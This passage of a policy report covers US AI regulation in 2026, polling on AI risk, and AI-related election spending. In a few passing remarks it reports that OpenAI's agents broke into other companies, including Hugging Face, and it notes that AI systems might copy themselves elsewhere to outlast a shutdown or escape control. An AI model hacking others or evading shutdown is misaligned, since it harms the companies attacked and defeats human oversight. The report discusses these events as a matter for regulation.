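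The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would give California its own auditing rules before national and international standards were ready. OpenAI supported them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework". Newsom, quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, said every level of government needed to act because of the technology's scale, and he called for national rules.

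### The return of the kill switch

Nine days later Newsom ordered state officials to bring the auditing laws into effect about a year early and to study an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that the kill switch idea came from the bill he had vetoed.

The recommendations he released in November go further than SB 1047, Wiener's bill, which required companies to be able to shut down their own models. Under the new proposal, state officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

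The state would also set safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and release. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident. The advisers suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, because an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

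The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which would restrict what companies do inside their laboratories, long before they release anything. Companies could still build stronger models by other means, so a cap isn't a pause, but a strict cap could slow the leading companies considerably.

Newsom attributes the change to the summer's incidents, especially the attack on Hugging Face. He is also widely expected to run for president, and voters have turned against the industry. Either the evidence or the polls could have led him to change, and his record doesn't show which mattered more. The recommendations need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so he can campaign on the rules without having to sign or enforce them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

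### Wiener, Bores and Rutinel

Wiener has won the congressional seat Pelosi is giving up and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation once he is sworn in.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to have a safety policy aimed at preventing disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. From January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. Bores lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026 after the industry spent heavily against him.

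Manny Rutinel, who will represent part of Colorado in the new Congress, helped write the state's 2024 AI law. It dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and Colorado has since replaced it with a weaker law. News reports often group Rutinel with Wiener and Bores as legislators who wrote strong AI laws, but a company could have built a superintelligence without breaking Colorado's.

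| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside audits of developers | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Required every year | Developers must be able to do it |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | Not required |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Required every year from 2028 | Not required |
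| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary, with rules for auditors | Not required |
| Newsom's November proposals | Need legislation | Required throughout development | The state could order it |

### What the 2028 contenders propose

JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois and another possible presidential candidate, signed the law requiring annual audits in July 2026. The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to explain how they manage risks from using their own models internally, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This makes it more relevant to superintelligence than a law that applies only when a model is released.

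Moore announced his plan on September 22. WMAR's *Governor Moore unveils Maryland AI plan with new protections* lists safety testing, independent audits, whistleblower protections and incident reporting as rules the state might adopt for advanced AI companies. Other parts of the plan would involve unions when employers introduce AI, protect children who use chatbots and restrict software that sets rents. Less than three weeks earlier, when a reporter asked him what he would do for workers who lost their jobs to AI, he offered no specific plan, according to WBFF's *Wes Moore says Marylanders have reason 'to be concerned’ about AI* (2026).

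He has since become more forceful, although he has said he isn't running for president. *Wes Moore links Washington's AI inaction to corruption and dark money* (Curi, 2026) reported that he thinks Congress should treat AI oversight as an emergency in the first 100 hours of Democratic control. When asked whether regulation would let China win, Moore answered, "This is a question of man versus machine." He also cited Genesis, as religious conservatives do, to argue that God gave humanity, not robots, dominion over the Earth.

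None of this amounts to a policy on superintelligence. Moore talks about people's fear of losing control, which could refer to their jobs or their government as easily as to a machine that nobody can switch off. Newsom's proposals address recursive self-improvement and loss of control, the main routes to a dangerous superintelligence, but don't prohibit building one. In his victory speech in November, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, another possible candidate, said technology executives were building bunkers while warning that their own creation might cause human extinction, NDTV Profit reported. The remark was an attack on the executives and contained no proposal. The contenders who have gone furthest, such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with her data-centre moratorium, come from the party's progressive wing.

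### The incoming majority

Democratic leaders in Congress haven't adopted Moore's 100-hour deadline. Jeffries plans to begin with health care, food assistance, immigration and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress. IBTimes UK's *Jeffries Sets Out Democrats' First Priorities* lists nothing on AI in his plans for the first 100 days. Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, has named electricity costs from data centres as a priority. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who is helping to draft priorities for Jeffries, promised public hearings and "reasonable guardrails on AI, and specifically data centers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). None of these promises requires limiting the most capable models.

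Other members are working on rules for frontier AI itself. Cantwell's six principles, published in October, include enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* explains that Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer when its AI does something that would be illegal for a person. Under such a law, Hugging Face might be able to sue OpenAI over the July attack much as it could sue a human hacker.

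Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants rules that reduce the risks without undermining innovation. She opposed SB 1047 in 2024. As of December 4, according to AP, lawmakers hadn't agreed on which ideas should go into a final bill, whether federal rules should override state laws, or whether to create a new Senate committee on AI.

Any law would still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, but hearings and subpoenas need none of these. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Ed Markey said technology executives would have to plant new forests to supply the paper for all the subpoenas. House Democrats have already asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Committees may therefore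 learn a lot about AI labs in 2027 even if Congress passes nothing.

### Too weak for the danger

Critics who want a halt say the mainstream's remedies don't match the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is comparable to Russian roulette. If he is right, publishing a safety plan is an inadequate response. In December, Irreplaceable, a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, began calling for a halt to all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws.

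The penalties are small. A first violation of the Illinois law costs at most $1 million, less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Reporting deadlines also start too late to help if a company doesn't know what its models are doing. OpenAI took days to notice the July attack, so a 48-hour limit that began on detection would have changed little. A shutdown order also depends on someone detecting the problem, and it may fail if a system has already copied itself to other computers.

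Audits could help with detection only if the auditors know what to look for. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that as models become more powerful, "it's harder to conduct oversight of them". Four of the governors who want a role in regulating AI acknowledged in November that government doesn't understand the technology well enough, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026).

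Supporters can answer that governments would gain that understanding through audits and incident reports, and that a pause would also need inspectors who could tell when it was safe to resume. Their rules can also become law. Purser sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, while the Sanders–Casar bill has little chance under Trump. But the rules that pass could still be inadequate. The mainstream position makes most sense for someone who thinks there will be time to tighten them after the first serious warnings. Tighter rules might come too late if an AI system could go from passing its tests to escaping human control within months.

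### Too heavy for the industry

The opposite criticism is that even these rules burden innovation. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, likes Cantwell's reliance on NIST because the agency usually writes flexible, voluntary guidance with the industry's help. That advantage would shrink if Congress made the standards enforceable, as she intends. Cato also criticizes her outline for not addressing conflicting state laws. Some Democrats also worry about burdening innovation, including Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who wants federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness".

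Defenders usually reply that the laws affect very few companies. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. David Sacks's complaint about fixed thresholds therefore applies here too. Illinois's revenue test gives smaller developers more lasting protection.

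OpenAI's conduct also suggests that the burden is tolerable. It endorsed the Illinois law and said that the laws of California, New York and Illinois were becoming a national framework in practice. Sacks might see that as further proof of regulatory capture. People who want a pause might instead conclude that OpenAI accepts these laws because they let it keep developing AI.

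## What each party's voters think

Most voters in both parties want the kind of safety rules that mainstream Democrats propose. A memo by Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns for regulation, cites a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank mainly concerned with competition with China, so the result doesn't come from people who want to slow AI down. Voters differ more about how dangerous AI is, and the parties have moved apart on that question.

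### Fear of extinction

In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Academics who ran a national survey in April 2025 also found little difference between the parties. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reported their finding that 56 percent of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity.

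By autumn 2026, Democrats and liberals were more likely than Republicans and conservatives to worry that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals are now concerned about this, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans said the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

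A Politico poll found the two sides closer together. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, just after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) divides the respondents by their 2024 presidential vote. On each side, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant or moderate risk brings the totals to 72 percent on the left and 61 percent on the right.

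These polls asked about AI, not specifically about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Even that result is hard to interpret, because a month earlier Trump had told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence".

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction may worry more about its misuse than about losing control of it. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 2026, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Those more concerned about misuse might support rules against it but see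 little need for a ban on superintelligence.

### How wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction from AI depends on the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were "concerned"; in Politico's, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk; and in Ipsos's, 33 percent saw a high one. "Concerned" is ambiguous, since people can be concerned because an outcome is likely or because it would be terrible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could truthfully tell one pollster that they're concerned and another that the risk isn't high.

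Wording matters as much in questions about policy. Politico asked whether to pause AI development or continue it, and 48 percent chose a pause while 31 percent wanted to continue. The split was 58 to 28 on the left and 44 to 40 on the right. About two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30 percent wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Some people who choose a pause over continuing would probably prefer something milder. Supporters of a pause could quote the Politico poll and opponents the Quinnipiac poll, although 77 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted either to stop or to slow down.

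*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found a similar preference for the middle in June 2026, with voters favoring mandatory safety standards over both a ban and no regulation. The institute wants such standards, so its questions deserve some scrutiny. Before asking voters about government tests of new models, for example, it told them the tests would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Voters might have supported the tests less if the question hadn't mentioned weapons.

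Mentioning China also affects the answer. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 chose developing AI carefully when the alternative was advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from September 16 to 18, 2026. Most thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, and most preferred slowing down to stopping. Although the Fox question made respondents choose between the two goals, many Americans thus want to move more slowly and still beat China, which is roughly what Amodei proposes.

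### Believing in the danger and voting on it

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't treat AI as a leading political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discussed a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between May 29 and June 3. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 percent thought so but did not name AI as one of their two top issues. Only 6 percent of all respondents named it.

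Only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and gave AI priority. So most of the 6 percent who ranked AI high were probably thinking of something else, such as their jobs. A politician who promised only to prevent extinction would be speaking to a small group of committed voters, though many others might agree.

Priorities can change quickly. Jain compared AI to abortion because polls didn't show how badly that issue would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The Argument polled voters before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies, so the poll's 6 percent figure may be out of date.

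### Party compared with age, sex and religion

The parties' voters differ most over who gains from AI and least over whether they want safety rules. The table includes two more surveys. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 citizens and asked those with jobs whether they worried about losing work to AI. In August, academics asked 1,000 adults about data centres in their communities. They published the results in Talking Points Memo as *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

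| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | | | | |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | Ipsos, October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 (by 2024 vote) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| **AI in general** | | | | |
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | Ipsos, October 2026 | 66% | 36% | 30 |
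| Opposed to a data centre in their community | Academic survey, August 2026 | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| Worried about losing their job or hours to AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| AI is bad for society | Ipsos, October 2026 | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, September 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |

Even with a gap of 16 points, the parties' voters overlap a lot. If the parties were the same size, Republicans would make up three in eight of the partisans who see a high risk of extinction. The gap also depends on the question. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes an Associated Press poll from September 2026 in which about 60 percent of voters supported limits on new data centres regardless of party, even though Democrats were much more likely to oppose one near their homes.

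Age matters nearly as much as party on some questions. In the Ipsos poll, 65 percent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. Sex and education also matter. Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) reported an April poll in which 60 percent of women without a college degree viewed AI unfavourably, as did 61 percent of Democrats.

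Clearer Thinking, a group that studies how people reason, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Despite warnings from church leaders, spirituality predicted only slightly more concern, as did being a woman. All the traits in the group's model together explained just 8 percent of the variation between people, so someone's party, sex and beliefs are poor predictors of how worried they are. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, but they surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, almost a year before Trump called the danger a hoax.

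### What the November votes measured

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Other reports, including the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, describe this combined 56 percent as voters moved by "AI and data centers". Two-thirds of voters also expected AI to do more harm than good.

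The 56 percent is much higher than the 6 percent in The Argument's poll. The summer's incidents and the campaign may explain part of the increase, but the questions also measured different things. Voters in The Argument's poll could name only two top issues, whereas a voter can call five or six issues major factors in the same vote. Nazzaro and Frazin note that voters' main concerns were the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

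Voters who tell the exit pollster that they expect AI to do more harm than good could be afraid of a superintelligence taking over, or could simply have lost work to a chatbot. When Ipsos asked Americans about separate risks in October, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction.

The local ballot measures have even less to do with superintelligence, since all of them would leave companies free to train one somewhere else. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and sided against the industry in 40, though counts vary between trackers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. Some measures banned data centres or temporarily halted their construction, others limited energy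 use or required a local vote before building, and one in Kansas prohibited a type of battery storage system. Some were only advisory.

Voters' explanations confirm that most had other reasons. When the academics asked people in August why they opposed data centres, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, including noise, and 10 percent their utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry, and some of those may have been thinking of surveillance or jobs. The towns that voted also weren't a random sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people already care about the subject.

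Voters' views of AI and of local data centres are somewhat connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. But most Republicans opposed a data centre near their homes and still voted Republican. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* described fear of extinction and hostility to data centres as separate forms of opposition to the same industry, which seems right.

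### Whether voters follow their leaders

Few voters have time to study AI, so many rely on signals from politicians they trust, which political scientists call party cues. In an experiment early in Trump's first term, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were especially likely to adopt whichever position they were told he held.

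Trump gave his supporters such a cue in September 2026. Within days, a conservative columnist praised him in PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) for dismissing a "moral panic", which the columnist compared to the Salem witch trials. But the parties had begun to diverge long before. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party that feels more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

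| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% |

Pew conducted its 2026 survey in June, so Trump's posts can't have caused the reversal, but party cues may still have contributed. Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by about the same amount in both parties. Among Democrats, it stayed level in 2024 and rose again after Trump returned to office in January 2025 and embraced the industry. The biggest changes since 2023 were among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely changed. We would expect this pattern if strong partisans were taking cues from their own leaders or reacting against the other side's.

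News about AI alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because both parties' voters live in the same economy. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 to 75 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 68 percent. Cues from party leaders can't explain everything either, because Republicans' concern had already fallen by four points between 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. Some worried Republicans may also have left the party, which would lower its average level of concern even if nobody changed their mind.

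The effect of the hoax posts is harder to determine. The Ipsos poll in October found a larger party gap than Politico's in mid-September, but Ipsos asked about a high risk and Politico about any risk from moderate upwards. A better test would be to ask the same people the same question before and after the posts. Researchers could also show Trump's words to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves' answers.

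About half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll that Boston 25 News reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* in the run-up to the midterms. Most people in both parties said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Sixty-seven percent of all adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

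One reason may be that Republicans hear conflicting cues. Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley, who are also trusted on the right, call the danger real. Neither party has a clear reputation on the issue to guide its voters. When a Fox poll in April made voters choose which party would handle AI better, 51 percent picked the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. An NBC poll of 1,000 registered voters a few weeks earlier did not require them to pick a party. According to The Washington Times (2026), 33 percent said both parties handled AI inadequately and 24 percent saw little difference between them.

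Some leaders have followed their voters on data centres. Trump strongly supported building them, but 52 percent of Republicans in the August survey didn't want one in their community. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing permits for new data centres.

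## Industry and safety money in elections and lobbying

In the 2026 elections, people who build AI or invest in it funded two rival networks of political committees, one to keep regulation light and the other to make it stricter. Smaller groups attacked candidates they considered too friendly to the industry. Most of these committees are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

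### From donor to advertisement

Leading the Future, the main industry network, began in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Its donors mainly want one national rule to replace state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna have together given $25 million, according to Gage. By October 14, 2026, the network's central committee had raised about $76 million, so these four people had provided nearly all of it.

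Leading the Future, the central committee, pays for advertisements through other committees. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports from the committee's federal accounts that it had passed $47 million to other committees and spent nothing directly for or against a candidate. Think Big, which supports Democrats, gets most of its money from Leading the Future, and American Mission is its Republican counterpart. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One Think Big ad praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The same investors had paid for both, but a viewer who looked up either committee would have to trace the money back another step to find this out.

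Many of the ads don't mention AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry, which in 2024 ran ads about whatever voters already cared about. The safety network's ads were similar. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, that consists largely of praise from Trump. It also quotes an ad saying that an Oregon Democrat, whom Think Big supported, stood up to big pharma.

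The safety network, Public First, includes the nonprofit Public First Action. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to counter Leading the Future. It has raised $80 million, half from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Such nonprofits can keep their donors secret, so the public doesn't know who gave much of the rest. The network's super PACs include Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

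*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's research and public education, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on candidates. In the spring of 2026, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

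Leading the Future has also made its spending hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions.

The two smaller groups want to punish candidates who side with the industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and from two unions of teachers and professors, the AFT and the AAUP. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) reported that it had raised $5 million by its launch in June 2026. Tomorrow Together relies on Democratic donors, and one of its leaders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*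 (Gold, 2026) reported that the group began a $2.5 million advertising campaign in October against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas.

### Which side the Alliance for a Better Future is on

The Alliance for a Better Future announced itself in March 2026 as a coalition of parents, technologists and conservatives who want safeguards for children and workers. Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The Institute for Family Studies, another member, presented the coalition as a response to lobbying by technology companies and to the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz helped fund. Gage describes the alliance as a pro-AI group allied with Leading the Future, but this seems to be a mistake.

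The alliance's chairman, Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass, gives a similar account in *Fighting for a Better Future*. He says the founders wanted states to restrict children's access to AI companions until Congress passed strong protections of its own. Leading the Future, by contrast, wants to stop states from making their own AI rules. The confusion may come from the alliance calling itself "pro-innovation", a label the industry also uses.

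The alliance is therefore socially conservative and favours regulation. In the autumn it spent about $2 million supporting Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, all three of whom lost. A conservative group has many reasons to want a Republican Senate, so the spending doesn't show that the alliance had changed its position on regulation. None of this establishes who paid for the ads.

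### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections run from $72 million to $250 million because they measure different things.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage | Spending for or against federal candidates by AI-focused super PACs, as of November 6 |
| $79 million | Molly White's tracker, cited by Stan | Spending by AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
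| $117 million | NDTV Profit | What Public First ($63 million) and Leading the Future ($54 million) say they spent on the midterms |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, as of late September |
| $250 million | White | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

The lowest figure uses data from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. The tracker follows a chosen list of committees through their reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, so it misses spending on state elections, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida. Staff, polling and nonprofit campaigns that don't ask anyone to vote for a candidate probably account for much of the remaining gap between $72 million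 and $117 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a slightly higher count of $79 million, from a tracker that uses a different list of committees.

The largest figure includes cryptocurrency money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million to cryptocurrency groups, which leaves about $80 million for AI. That matches White's tracker. The two industries share donors, including Andreessen and Horowitz, but a candidate may have received cryptocurrency money because of a vote on banking rules rather than a position on AI.

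Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations, some of which were still unspent on election day. Adding the $47 million that Leading the Future sent to other committees to what those committees then spent would count the same money twice. Announced totals can also include pledges. The Leading the Future network said it had $140 million committed, but Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

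The industry raised more money than the safety side in the first half of the year, and safety groups described themselves as underdogs. But by Gage's count, safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million on federal candidates, while the industry's committees spent $27.9 million. These totals may rise because committees had until December 3 to report on the last weeks of the campaign.

### Larger gifts from the same people

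Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, over six times what the AI super PACs spent on federal candidates. Miller and colleagues report that about $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. They also report that Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million. Each of these four donors gave only part of the money to Leading the Future.

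Some of the rest went to MAGA Inc., the super PAC allied with Trump. Its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed on December 3, shows that it paid out $471.2 million in 2026 and had $3.5 million left. More than $100 million of the money it paid out went to two other committees, so this total can't simply be added to theirs either. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $2.5 million during the filing period, which began in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Super PAC prezydenta Trumpa wydał 471 mln dolarów na wybory w USA*.

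A gift to a party is weak evidence of the donor's views on superintelligence. In September, Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but he still gave hundreds of millions of dollars to help a party whose leaders had rejected it. He also has interests in rockets, cars, taxes and immigration. Whatever a donor's reasons, the recipients know who helped them. If money buys influence over AI policy, a large gift to the president's super PAC may buy more than an advertisement in a safe congressional district.

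### Lobbyists and foundations

Lobbyists can deal directly with whoever wins an election. In its federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million that year on subjects that included children's safety and competition law. Companies must list the issues they lobby on but not how much they spend on each, so outsiders can't tell how much of this money went to lobbying about the most capable models.

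The disclosures also leave out most advertising meant to influence policy. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million in August, when it began a campaign in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). Public First Action announced a $15 million project in July to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). Meta planned to spend $65 million through committees focused on state politics, a reasonable priority when states write most of the rules.

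Charities cannot legally support candidates, but they can pay for research, public education and a limited amount of lobbying. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, got much of its money from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. The gift was worth about $665 million on paper, though the cryptocurrency's price was falling fast. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Dustin Moskovitz, the early backer of Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund many other AI safety groups through their foundation, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

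Philanthropists also fund groups that disagree with the safety movement. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. On the right, American Compass has received money from the Hewlett Foundation, which also supports many progressive causes.

Such grants can affect which groups have staff and get noticed. Critics sometimes treat them as proof that a movement is artificial, but a grant may only show that the donor and the group already agreed. The Center for AI Safety, which helped set up Humans First, influenced whether the group started but apparently had much less influence over what it became.

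### What the win rates measure

With two races still uncalled, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had won, but most were running in safe seats. In March 2026 American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican. Trump had endorsed both. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that each won more than half the vote in a primary, so neither race was close.

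A committee with no influence could do just as well. If it backs 45 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and three who each have a 50 percent chance, it can expect about 44 winners, a success rate of 92 percent. White found the same pattern for Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

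Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where a committee linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who had taken her late brother Lindsey's seat in July. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

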